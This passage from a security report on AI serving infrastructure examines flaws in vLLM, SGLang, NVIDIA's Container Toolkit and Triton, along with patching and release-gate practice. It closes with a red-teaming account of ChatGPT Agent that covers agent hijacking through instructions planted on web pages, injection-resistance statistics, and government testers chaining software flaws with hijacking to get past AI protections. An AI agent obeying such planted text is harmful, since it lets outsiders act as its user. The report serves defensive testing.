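| Contamination between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Slowdown of other users | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

#### Contaminated answers

Zhao and colleagues measured the harm from one contamination bug in vLLM by giving a larger model school arithmetic questions with known answers. They ran each question ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request, and ten times alongside a request designed to trigger the bug. One question asked how many baby outfits a woman has after gifts of 24, 48 and 15. The model answered 87 when the question ran alone. Alongside the trigger, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 every time, in fluent prose. In another case, it first said that a school had planted 3,200 trees, then worked out the correct figure, 1,240. The server reported no error in either case.

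A test that sends one request at a time would miss this flaw, because the model answers correctly when it handles only one request. A benchmark run at low load would miss it too. An operator who saw the 63 would probably blame the model, since models make this kind of arithmetic mistake.

The attacker could corrupt an answer but not control its content. When the researchers replaced the text of the trigger request with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. This is evidence against a leak of one user's words to another. It is also hard to reconcile with the study's description of such errors as values copied from another request, since the wrong answer, 63, is the correct sum without the 24.

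It is disputed whether the bug is a security flaw. Its entry in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, dates from 27 April and gives it a medium severity score of 5.6. By 25 August the entry was labelled "disputed", with a note that the proposed patch had not fixed the problem. The entry quotes a third party who offers a harmless explanation: vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, groups of different sizes can use different arithmetic routines, and the resulting small rounding differences can change the output.

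The identical spoiled answers fit that explanation quite well, because the size of a group doesn't depend on what its members wrote. The near-tie check and the stable output when a normal request ran alongside are evidence against it, though a normal request may form a group of a different size from the trigger's. vLLM has a setting that makes output independent of grouping, and repeating the experiment with it on should largely settle the matter. If the answer still gives the woman 63 outfits, rounding is not the cause. Until somebody does this, at least this one of the seven confirmed contamination findings is less secure than it appears in the table.

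#### A slowdown without an error

In the test of the vLLM slowdown, eight simulated customers sent ordinary requests while one attacker kept sending the same valid request, one at a time. Before the attack, the customers completed 3,618 requests and typically waited 12 milliseconds for the first token. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests got a first token, after a typical wait of 18.8 seconds. After those 16, no customer received anything until the attack stopped, when waiting times returned to normal.

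Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold slowdown. The ratio of their median waits is about 1,550, so the published figure presumably comes from a different average or a different run. Both figures understate the damage because they can only include requests that got a reply.

A request that needs a lot of computation normally delays others by occupying the GPU. In this attack, the GPU was idle part of the time because the attacker's request added work to the CPU loop that feeds every request to the GPU, and the operating system kept pausing that loop. A fairer scheduler inside the engine wouldn't help, because it can't act while the loop is paused. Rate limits that count requests would do little to stop an attacker who sends one at a time.

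#### A crash that arrives late

GRIEF crashed SGLang within about two minutes with a sequence of 53 events. SGLang accepted each kind of request when it arrived by itself. The crash required a nearly full cache, prompts of mixed lengths and several adapters at the same time. Under these conditions, the scheduler's list of active adapters stopped matching the adapters in memory, and the engine shut itself down when it encountered an impossible batch.

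SGLang kept answering other requests for a while after the fault was triggered, so its logs showed normal work until the crash. An engineer reading them would have had little reason to suspect requests that had already succeeded. GRIEF saves the whole timed sequence, and replaying it crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds.

The study covers two engines, mostly with one very small model, and fuzzing can't show that an engine has no flaws left. A live service may have rate limits or automatic restarts that reduce the harm. The small model and fast processor rule out overloaded hardware as the cause of the failures.

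### Code copied from engine to engine

The other serious flaws in these engines are of a kind that security testers have known for decades. A large model runs as several processes, often on several machines, that send each other messages. Many engines send these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and pack the contents with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle contains both data and instructions for rebuilding the object, and the receiving program carries out those instructions. If the port that receives the messages doesn't restrict who can connect, anyone who can reach it can run code on the server.

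In 2024 Oligo Security found this mistake in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models, and then found nearly identical code in other companies' engines because programmers had copied it. The faulty file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both for its own engine. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and published it in November 2025, thirteen months after Meta's fix.

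| Software | Fix | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | JSON, a format that carries only data, replaced pickle |
| vLLM | May 2025 | A newer core without the flaw became the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | The engine checks a cryptographic code on each message |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Another data-only format, msgpack, replaced pickle |
| SGLang | Incomplete in November 2025 | Partial fixes only |
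| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research engine | None by November 2025 | Nothing |

Even the severity was uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) lists scores of both 6.3 and 9.3 for Meta's flaw, one medium and one critical.

Vulnerability scanners miss flaws in copied code because a CVE belongs to a named product. When vLLM's flaw received a CVE in May 2025, scanners could warn vLLM's users, but SGLang's users got no warning even though they had the same code. The vLLM fix also relied on a new default, so it doesn't protect operators who have deliberately kept the old core.

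Oligo recorded demonstrations of the attack against two engines and reported no real attacks. It found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet and identified some as production inference servers. Plenty of software unrelated to AI also uses ZeroMQ, so the total is a poor estimate of how many engines were exposed.

Such a flaw can remain in the software long after it becomes public, as happened with SGLang. On 10 March 2026 Antiproof, a group of security researchers, reported several SGLang flaws to the maintainers, including one in the port that handles image generation. The next day the security company Orca, which had found the image port flaw independently, published it. On 12 March CERT/CC issued a notice covering that flaw and a similar one elsewhere in SGLang. Version 0.5.10 fixes both. Since two teams found the same flaw independently, it is safer to assume that an attacker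 could too.

Antiproof's other findings became public in May, ten weeks after its report. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported that no patch was available and that the maintainers had not replied. On 16 July CERT/CC described the same pickle flaw in another part of SGLang, a backup system for models built from many specialised sub-networks. The maintainers had begun moving to msgpack by then, but pickle was still the default.

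Two weeks later CERT/CC listed six more SGLang flaws, again without a patch. One let attackers get round an earlier defence because SGLang's list of operations to block while reading a pickle was incomplete. Another let anyone on the network copy all of a model's weights, without breaking into anything else, from any server whose operator hadn't set an access key. For a company that keeps its weights secret, this flaw is the worst of the six.

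The usual defence is to keep these ports on a private network, and CERT/CC agrees that exposure to untrusted networks carries the highest risk. A private network does not protect the ports from an intruder who is already inside it.

### One video link and two flaws

CVE-2026-22778 let an outsider take over a vLLM server by sending it a link to a video. The attack combined a flaw in vLLM with one in a library that ships with it.

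An operating system normally loads a program's data at random places in memory, so an attacker who can corrupt that memory doesn't know which address to target. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned the full error message to the sender, including the address of an object in memory. The developers estimated that this leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE programme, repeats the estimate in its entry for the flaw, *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026). By itself the leak is minor, and the CVSS formula would give it 5.3.

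The other flaw in the chain was in FFmpeg, a program for decoding video. vLLM reads video through a library called OpenCV, which includes its own copy of FFmpeg. A crafted image format within a video could make that copy write past the end of a memory buffer. Combined with the leaked address, this let the attacker run commands, which is why the chain scores 9.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical because the attacker needs no account or help from a user. According to the developers' advisory, reproduced by GitLab, the attack works before the server checks a key, but only on servers that run a video model.

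The FFmpeg flaw, the dangerous half of the vLLM chain, was public for 147 days before the chain was. In that time, anyone who had read the FFmpeg notice could have checked which inference engines decode video. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951*, somebody reported the flaw on 4 August 2025 and it became public on 8 September. GitHub reserved an identifier for the vLLM chain on 9 January 2026, so the maintainers or the finder had evidently raised it by then. The chain, which affected every release from 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, became public on 2 February, with a fix in version 0.14.1. According to OX Security, the vLLM developers corrected both halves by removing the addresses from error messages and updating OpenCV.

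Companies that package vLLM in their own products have to update those products too. Red Hat sells containers with vLLM inside and learned of the flaw on 3 February. The version numbers of its corrected containers appear to be build times, and if so, Red Hat built the first on 13 February and the last on 25 June. In the meantime, it found no mitigation simple and stable enough to recommend to all its customers, although OX Security suggested switching off the video feature. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.01* lists vLLM 0.11.1 as the engine in its container, which is in the affected range. NVIDIA may have patched its copy separately, but a customer can't tell from the version number.

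Operators who build their own containers from a Linux distribution face a different version of this problem. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), last updated that October, lists a fix for the FFmpeg flaw in one long-term release. For three older ones, the maintainers judged the fix too intrusive to make.

### From disclosure to attack

On 3 February, the day after the vLLM chain was disclosed, CISA recorded no known attacks on it. Attackers moved faster against LMDeploy, a less widely used open-source inference engine. On 21 April 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker make the server fetch any address in place of an image, including addresses inside the operator's own network. The security company Sysdig was running a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks. Its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports the first attack within about 12 hours, and Chizhik's *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626*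 (2026) gives the exact interval as 12 hours and 31 minutes. The attacker spent less than eight minutes probing the cloud provider's machine-credential service and two databases on the internal network.

vLLM had a flaw of the same kind, which NIST's database, the NVD, lists as fixed in 0.14.1. LMDeploy's flaw had a score of only 7.5, so a policy of patching critical flaws first would have put it in the second rank.

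One visit to a decoy doesn't show how many real servers attackers broke into, but Sysdig says it saw the same pattern repeatedly over six months, even for software with few users. Sysdig's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, partly blame language models. The LMDeploy notice named the faulty file and parameter and included the vulnerable code, which Sysdig considers enough for a commercial model to write an attack. Vague notices would slow such attackers a little, but operators need the details to tell whether they are affected. Zhao and colleagues left out the exact trigger for their contamination bug, but the GCVE entry links to a public bug report that it marks as containing an exploit.

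In April 2026, the developers of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, disclosed a flaw that let anyone with an ordinary key run commands on the server. CISA confirmed on 8 June that attackers were using it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that researchers at Horizon3.ai had found a separate flaw in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses, that let attackers exploit the first flaw without a key. LiteLLM's own severity score and description did not reflect this. Nobody has published details of the attacks, so they may have begun well before June.

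If attackers need half a day and a careful supplier takes eleven days to build its first corrected container, a developer can't rely on patching alone. Before release, the developer should also rehearse a mitigation it could apply within hours, such as turning off video input, and find out what that breaks.

### Testing the engine before a release

A tester who has the engine for two weeks has time to run a fuzzer such as GRIEF, since the researchers spent eight hours per engine and found the SGLang crash within minutes. Testers can search quickly with the small model, but they should rerun any sequence that causes trouble on the release model, with its real hardware and batch sizes. Some test accounts should send questions with known answers while others create mixed traffic with cancellations and adapter changes, and the testers should compare the answers with those from an idle server.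 They should also measure each customer's waiting time, because the engine's error log may show no errors while customers receive no responses. To find the pickle flaws, which this kind of fuzzing will miss, someone needs to read the source code or send hostile messages to the internal ports.

Most of these flaws exist only under certain settings, so testing the engine's standard configuration may reveal little about the security of the service customers will use.

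| Flaw | Servers exposed |
|---|---|
| vLLM video chain (CVE-2026-22778) | Those with a video model |
| SGLang image port (CVE-2026-3059) | Those with multimodal generation on |
| SGLang backup system (CVE-2026-14890) | Those with that backup on |
| SGLang theft of weights (CVE-2026-15978) | Those with no access key |
| SGLang leak of keys (CVE-2026-15977) | Those with only an administrator's key |
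| SGLang crash found by GRIEF | Those with several adapters under heavy load |

Reading the configuration file is not enough either. vLLM has a setting that forbids a downloaded model from running its own code on the server. According to the security company Rapid7, vLLM's code for two model families ignored that setting and always let the model's code run in version 0.14.1, the same release that fixed the video chain. The maintainers had already tried to fix the problem twice. Testers can check whether the setting works by loading a harmless model whose code would leave a visible mark if it ran.

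Testers should check libraries packed inside other libraries, as FFmpeg was inside OpenCV, because a scanner that reads only the operating system's list of installed software can miss them. For each known flaw, they should check whether a customer's input can reach it. A flaw in a decoder that opens links from strangers is a higher priority than one in a decoder that nobody can send a file to. They should also search the engine's code for pickle on any network port and for copied sections, since a copied flaw may have no identifier to look up.

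The work needs repeating at every upgrade. vLLM went from 0.14.1 to 0.25.0 between February and October 2026, roughly one release every three or four weeks. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders exhaust a server's memory through the code for Nemotron-VL, one of the two model families whose code had ignored the safety setting. The flaw was present from 0.10.2 onwards, so an operator who upgraded promptly to get the fix for the video chain still had it until October. A developer that serves a single model could remove the code for the other families from its container before the test, which would reduce the amount of code that testers have to examine and attackers can exploit.

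## NVIDIA: flaws below the model, and fixes that must be checked

Even a model container stripped down to the code it needs can depend on software outside it. Many models run on NVIDIA's graphics processors, which a container normally can't use without the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of programs on the host that connects the two. Because the toolkit isn't part of the container, a test of the container doesn't cover it. Customers who run the container on their own servers have to keep the toolkit up to date.

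### How a container reaches the graphics processor

A container normally sees only its own files. To use a graphics processor, a program inside it also needs access to the device and to driver libraries that match the host's driver. The toolkit supplies both while the container is starting. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the host creates the container, then runs a hook before starting the container's own program. The hook, a program that the toolkit has registered, reads the container's configuration, including which processors it should get, and adds the devices and libraries.

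The hook has to run on the host with high privileges, because a container can't give itself a device, but it works on files chosen by whoever built the image. Wiz, a cloud security company, points out that many of the restrictions on a running container are not yet in force when the hook runs. A mistake in the hook can therefore give the image's author access to the host and to every other customer's container on it.

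An attacker must first get an image onto the machine. Some cloud companies let customers run their own containers on shared processors, and an attacker there needs only an account. At a company that runs only its own images, the attacker must trick an employee into running a downloaded one or tamper with the registry. Closing the host off from the internet does little against either route, so Wiz advises operators to ignore internet exposure when deciding which machines to patch first. In September 2024, Wiz estimated that more than 35% of cloud environments had a vulnerable toolkit. The share that let strangers supply images is presumably much smaller.

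Ben-Sasson and Riancho, two of Wiz's researchers, tried the first of these flaws, CVE-2024-0132, on two commercial services. Replicate runs models that its users package as containers. The researchers escaped from their own container and found the password to a central database that queued work for all the models. With it they could have read and interfered with other customers' prompts and results, including private ones. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace, the host held credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which could have given access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

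In each case, the escape gave the researchers access to only one machine, and they used credentials stored there to reach the other customers. Replicate and DigitalOcean could have limited this further damage without waiting for NVIDIA. A tester who looks only for escapes would miss this risk, so tests should also cover what an intruder could find on the host.

### One flaw and its incomplete fix

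CVE-2024-0132 is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. The toolkit checked that all the library files it was about to attach to the container's file system lay inside the container, then attached them one by one. Attaching one file could change what the next entry on the list pointed to, so the toolkit could attach the host's entire file system. The attacker could then read everything on the host and go on to take control of it. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) gives the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.0.

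Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2 on 26 September. Based on NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the fix appears to make the toolkit skip directories and symbolic links when it attaches libraries. Wiz's attack had relied on such entries. But an attacker could still exploit the gap between the check and the use in another way.

Wiz credits NVIDIA's own security team with finding that the fix was incomplete. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that the company's researchers found the problem while reviewing the patch. *CVE-2025-23359* by Yupeng (2025), who writes from a Huawei address, also reports finding a bypass. NVIDIA gave the bypass a separate identifier, CVE-2025-23359. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the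 identifier's publication to 12 February 2025, 139 days after the first fix. Throughout that time, an operator who had installed 1.16.2 had followed NVIDIA's advice, and a scanner that compares version numbers would have reported the machine as repaired.

The bypass is scored 8.3, lower than the original flaw's 9.0, although the attacker gets the same control of the host. Yupeng's breakdown of the score rates the attack complexity as high, which means success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control. On a shared service where customers can start one container after another, an attacker can keep trying, so the lower score probably overstates the difference in risk.

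NVIDIA dealt with the bypass in version 1.17.4 by switching off the vulnerable feature by default. The feature lets a container built with a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its processors, run on a host with an older driver. Some customers needed it. When Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added 1.17.4 to one of its machine images on 17 February, it told customers in its *Release Notes Archive* how to make their software find the newer libraries without the feature. Operators could also switch the feature back on, but Trend Micro warns that 1.17.4 is exploitable with it enabled.

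### The feature returns with a different flaw

NVIDIA restored the feature in version 1.17.5 through a new hook. On 17 May 2025, at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Wiz reported that an attacker could use this hook to escape from a container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook ran with full privileges on the host but took its environment variables, the named settings that a program reads when it starts, from the container image. The image's author could use those settings to make the hook load the author's own code. The attack didn't depend on timing, and the demonstration image needed only three lines of build instructions.

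NVIDIA published its bulletin on the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, on 15 July, 59 days after the report. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), which reproduces NVIDIA's own entry, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0. CISA recorded no known attacks at the time.

Toolkit versions 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 were exposed to NVIDIAScape unless the operator had switched off the new hook. Earlier versions were exposed only if the operator used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing devices to containers. CDI bypasses the code that contains CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359, so operators who had moved to it were protected from those earlier escapes but exposed to NVIDIAScape.

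Some users had another reason to be running a vulnerable version. Version 1.17.7 caused some containers to fail, so NVIDIA advised affected users to return to 1.17.6 and pin it (stop the package manager from upgrading it) until the next release. That release, 1.17.8, fixed both the failures and the security flaw. NVIDIA had announced 1.16.2 as a critical security update, but its notes for 1.17.8 describe a bugfix release and don't mention a security flaw. NVIDIA may have been withholding that information until the July bulletin. Operators who had pinned 1.17.6 and whose containers worked had little reason to remove the pin.

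| Toolkit version | NVIDIA's change | Weakness found in that version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16.2 | Skipped directories and links when attaching libraries | Another route through the same gap (CVE-2025-23359) |
| 1.17.4 | Switched the feature off by default | Same flaw if the operator switches it on |
| 1.17.5 | Restored the feature through a new hook | Image could run code on the host (CVE-2025-23266) |
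| 1.17.8 | Corrected the hook | Another timing flaw (CVE-2026-24260) |
| 1.19.1 | Corrected that timing flaw | |

The last flaw in the table became public on 1 July 2026, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists every version through 1.19.0 as affected. The toolkit was still vulnerable to the same general kind of error almost two years after Wiz's first report, which is a reason not to treat any single fix as final.

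### What a retest should try

The NIST guide's rule that a retest should repeat the original test exactly is sound for confirming that a reported attack no longer works. But version 1.16.2 would probably have passed such a retest, because NVIDIA had blocked the entries that Wiz's attack used. To find the bypass, testers had to ask why the attack had worked and look for other ways to exploit the same cause. Citing NVIDIA's incomplete repair, Trend Micro recommends validating every security patch immediately after installation.

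A release gate should therefore give testers time after the fix arrives and let them see what changed in the code. If the developer schedules the retest for the last afternoon before launch, testers will only have time to repeat the old attack. The finding should also stay on file after it passes. When a supplier has closed a hole by switching a feature off, the developer should reopen the finding whenever the supplier changes that feature; NVIDIA made such a change in 1.17.5. Settings can also be renamed. In February 2025 Wiz advised operators to keep a particular option in place, but NVIDIA deprecated it in 1.17.7 in favour of one with a different name, so a checklist that used the old name would soon be out of date.

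Most developers couldn't have retested the 2024 fix, though, because Wiz withheld the technical details until February 2025 to give operators time to patch. This was reasonable, but it left everyone else relying on NVIDIA's assurance that the fix worked. So Wiz advises against using containers as the only barrier between customers. It recommends adding a stronger one, such as virtualisation, which gives each customer a virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who breaks out of a container is then still inside a virtual machine that holds only the attacker's own data.

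Stronger container sandboxes are a less certain remedy. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 also affected gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers more tightly. The host's files could appear inside gVisor's sandbox too, although the final step to full control needed adjustment on some versions of Linux. Virtual machines cost more to run and make it harder to share one processor among several customers, so a cloud company may be tempted to do without them. But a developer that uses virtual machines can reasonably launch even if a toolkit flaw will stay unpatched for a week. A developer that relies on containers alone should delay the launch, or at least stop running strangers' images until the fix is installed and tested.

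### Three flaws in Triton

NVIDIA also makes Triton Inference Server, an open-source inference engine that runs models built with many frameworks. Each framework has its own backend, a module that runs its models. Wiz examined the Python backend because several other backends depend on it, so an operator may be using it without having chosen to.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker without an account could take over the server. Two processes in Triton's Python backend exchange data through a region of shared memory whose name is supposed to be secret, but an oversized request made the server return an error message containing the name. Triton also lets customers exchange data with it through their own shared memory, to avoid sending large files over the network, and it didn't check that the region a customer named was theirs. With the leaked name, the attacker could read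 and alter the backend's private memory, and corrupt it until the server ran the attacker's commands. In vLLM's video flaw, an error message also leaked information the attacker needed.

NVIDIA assigned three identifiers to this chain. The Hacker News (2025) lists the scores for the first two below, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-23334* (2025) gives NVIDIA's score for the third.

| Flaw | What it allows by itself | Score |
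|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23319 | Writing outside the intended memory | 8.1 |
| CVE-2025-23320 | Learning internal information through an oversized request | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-23334 | Reading outside the intended memory | 5.9 |

A gate that blocks a release only for critical findings, with scores of 9.0 or more, would have let all three flaws through, and the one scored 5.9 might not even have come up at the meeting.

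That score depends on one judgement. NVIDIA rated the attack complexity of the out-of-bounds read as high, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it low and arrived at 7.5, according to cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-23334* (2025), an unofficial copy of its entry. Both agreed on everything else. In the CVSS formula, the impact is 3.60 either way, and the complexity rating changes the exploitability:

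High complexity: 3.60 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 5.82, which rounds up to 5.9

Low complexity: 3.60 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5

NVIDIA didn't explain its rating in the entry. One plausible reason for choosing "high" is that an attacker needs inside information, such as the name of the memory region, before the read is useful. That would be fair for the read alone, but the leaky error message gives the attacker this information and so removes the difficulty that kept the read's score down. The 8.1 for the out-of-bounds write is also what the formula gives for a hard attack over the network that ends in full control. If the leak makes the attack easy, the formula gives 9.8, and an analyst who scored the whole chain as one flaw could defend that figure.

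To notice this, the people doing triage have to write down what each flaw gives an attacker and what each one requires, then look for matches. They can't compare everything, because 200 findings make 19,900 pairs. Comparing findings within one component is manageable, and would have been enough here, since all three flaws were in the Python backend. Written descriptions sometimes help. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, warns in its advisory on a Triton error message (August 2025) that the flaw can be used "in conjunction with other vulnerabilities" to run code with full administrator rights.

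Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. The same bulletin contained three other Triton flaws with scores of 9.1 to 9.8, according to a notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre. A team that patched only critical flaws would probably have installed the update because of those three, and fixed the chain by chance.

A month later, NVIDIA's September *Security Bulletin* (2025) described another flaw in the shared memory, which let an attacker corrupt memory by identifying and accessing the region that the Python backend uses. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists it as CVE-2025-23329, corrected in version 25.08. The description closely resembles the middle of Wiz's chain. NVIDIA listed only a crash as the consequence, so it may be a lesser variant, but an operator who had retested 25.07 with Wiz's attack alone could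 easily have missed it. AhnLab reported that NVIDIA was still fixing security flaws in Triton in August 2026.

### Keeping a released container patched

More flaws in a container become known after its release, so suppliers of model containers, such as NVIDIA with its ready-made NIM containers, have to keep scanning images that have already passed their release checks. When a scan finds a flaw that needs fixing, engineers rebuild and retest the image, and customers have to install the new version.

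How long this takes depends on how many companies a fix passes through before it reaches the user. Amazon distributed NVIDIA's July 2025 toolkit fixes through AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125*, an advisory for its version of Linux. Vulners' *CVE-2025-23267* covers a second toolkit flaw that Amazon fixed in the same update. The entry dates Amazon's advisories to 17 July and lists a SUSE Linux update on 25 November, more than four months later. Vulners collects these dates from other databases, so they are approximate, but a clerical error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

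Suppliers can make updates easier to accept by maintaining supported branches, older version lines that receive security fixes without new features. Cohere did this when it repaired three lines of North at once. NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23359 in 1.17.4, and its notes list no 1.16.3. An operator on 1.16.2 had to take the 1.17 line's new features along with the repair, and then test whether those features had broken anything. With supported branches, the supplier has to build and test each line for every fix.

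Rebuilding a product for every flaw a scanner lists would be slow, and some of those flaws can't do any harm in that product. For example, a library may include a faulty video decoder, but the product never accepts video. Suppliers can record such cases in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) file, which a scanner can read. For each flaw, the supplier lists the product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. If the product is not affected, the supplier should give a reason, such as that the vulnerable code is absent or that an attacker can't reach it.

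Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23359* explains the company's rating of the flaw. Red Hat says that its containers with the toolkit use CDI, which the flaw doesn't affect, and that an attack needs a specially crafted image, which none of its signed images are. It rates the flaw "important" instead of "critical" because, in its view, customers don't typically allow unsigned images from attackers to run. The lower rating is reasonable for a bank that runs only approved software, but it doesn't apply to a cloud company that rents processors to the public and routinely runs unsigned images.

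A VEX record would also show whether NVIDIA had separately patched the engine inside its vLLM container against the video flaw, which customers can't tell from the container's version number. Without a record, they have to ask NVIDIA or test the container themselves.

### Whether to demand zero known flaws

Buyers of containers often make the reasonable request for a scan that shows no known flaws. Suppliers reasonably reply that many of the listed flaws can't be reached, and that removing them leaves engineers less time to fix the ones that can.

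The buyer can count flaws but usually can't check whether each one is reachable. The supplier has a commercial interest in finding that they aren't, and even an honest supplier makes mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical image scan lists 300 flaws and the supplier marks 290 of them "not affected". If it is wrong about one in a hundred, about three exploitable flaws disappear from the buyer's scan and probably won't be reviewed again. Reachability can also change, because an attacker who has broken into a container can use faulty programs there that no customer's request could have reached.

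The supplier can answer that scanners are often wrong. Wiz listed version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster, as vulnerable to NVIDIAScape, but NVIDIA lists only versions up to 25.3.0. A scanner that followed Wiz would flag a repaired version, and a buyer who rejects everything the scanner flags would reject it. Constant rebuilding is also risky because updates can break things, as version 1.17.7 of the toolkit did.

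A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it appears. On 16 May 2025, the NVIDIAScape flaw had no published identifier, so a scanner couldn't have listed it. For most of the preceding winter, scanners would have shown CVE-2024-0132 as fixed on machines where the bypass worked. The buyer's rule rewards the supplier for removing flaws on the list, but at those times the toolkit's worst flaws weren't on it.

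On balance, the supplier's approach is better if the buyer can check it. It takes a few minutes to check that a feature is off, but it is hard to verify that an attacker can't reach a flaw. A buyer could accept only exceptions that name a condition as easy to check as the first, and test a sample of them. Each exception should cover only one flaw, because using CDI was a valid reason for an exception for CVE-2024-0132 and its bypass but would not have been for NVIDIAScape.

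Suppliers can avoid part of the argument by shipping less software. In the February 2025 update, AWS removed two of NVIDIA's CUDA components from its machine image because of known flaws. Once a component is removed, its flaws no longer appear on the buyer's scan and intruders can't exploit them, so neither side has to prove anything about them. This works only for software that customers can do without, and they can't do without the toolkit.

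## ChatGPT Agent: government testers around a launch

It is also hard to judge which flaws attackers can reach when a product runs entirely on its developer's own machines. In July 2025 US government testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had just released, and at first thought both were useless to attackers. They then found a way to exploit both by tricking the AI model inside the product.

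### An agent that browses as its user

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. The agent carries out multi-step tasks for a user by itself, such as finding a hotel and filling in the booking form. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the product's tests and risks, lists the agent's tools as a web browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index database, the agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, not on the user's own machine.

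Many tasks require the agent to be logged in to a site, such as the user's email. The remote browser keeps that session open, so whoever controls the browser can act as the user on every site with an open session, without knowing any passwords.

An outsider can try to gain that control through agent hijacking, planting text in what an agent reads so that it follows the outsider's instructions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, studies the problem. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces hijacking to an old weakness in computer systems, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. An agent's model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one input, so a sentence on the page can work as an instruction. The pickle flaws in inference engines had the same cause, but engineers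 could fix those by switching to a data-only format. Language models have no equivalent fix, because their purpose is to follow instructions in ordinary language.

An attacker can do more by combining hijacking with ordinary software flaws. A hijacked agent can do only what its developer allows. A flaw in the agent's virtual computer might get an attacker past those restrictions, but strangers normally can't send anything to that computer. The agent gives them a way to do so because it reads pages that strangers have written.

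At launch, OpenAI used automated monitors to look for hijacking attempts, and the agent was supposed to ask the user before buying anything or sending an email. It paused when the user went away while it was working somewhere sensitive, such as a bank account. Its terminal could download only images and certain datasets, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory so that a hijacker couldn't steal its contents.

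OpenAI also trained the model to ignore planted instructions and compared it with Operator, its earlier browsing agent. The table shows the share of attacks that each resisted.

| Test in the visual browser | Operator (o3 version) | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 89% | 95% |
| Attempts to leak data already in the conversation | 80% | 78% |
| Attempts to make the agent fetch data and leak it | 75% | 67% |

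The new agent did slightly worse than its predecessor on the first kind of data theft and clearly worse on the second, where the share of attacks it resisted fell from 75% to 67%. Under Cohere's rule against significant regressions, that drop should at least have prompted an investigation. OpenAI points out that these tests cover the model without the monitors and confirmations around it, so the safety of the launch depended heavily on those layers.

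Results like these also depend on who writes the attacks, and a developer that tests only known attacks will overestimate its model's resistance. In tests that CAISI published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for that model. The best of them worked 81% of the time on tasks the testers had not used to develop it.

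Several cybersecurity organisations attacked ChatGPT Agent with planted instructions before launch, looking mainly for ways to steal data. OpenAI withheld details of the attacks and repairs to avoid helping future attackers, and it didn't publish how many there were.

### Two flaws that seemed useless

The main public account of CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system was built. The team later attacked the released product and found the two flaws, which tests before launch had missed. OpenAI dates the collaboration to July, so CAISI probably found them within two weeks of the release.

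OpenAI describes the flaws as traditional software vulnerabilities but hasn't published their causes. CAISI first concluded that security measures in the product's design kept attackers from exploiting them. Its team later combined the flaws with agent hijacking and also got past several of the AI-based protections. The full exploit chain worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

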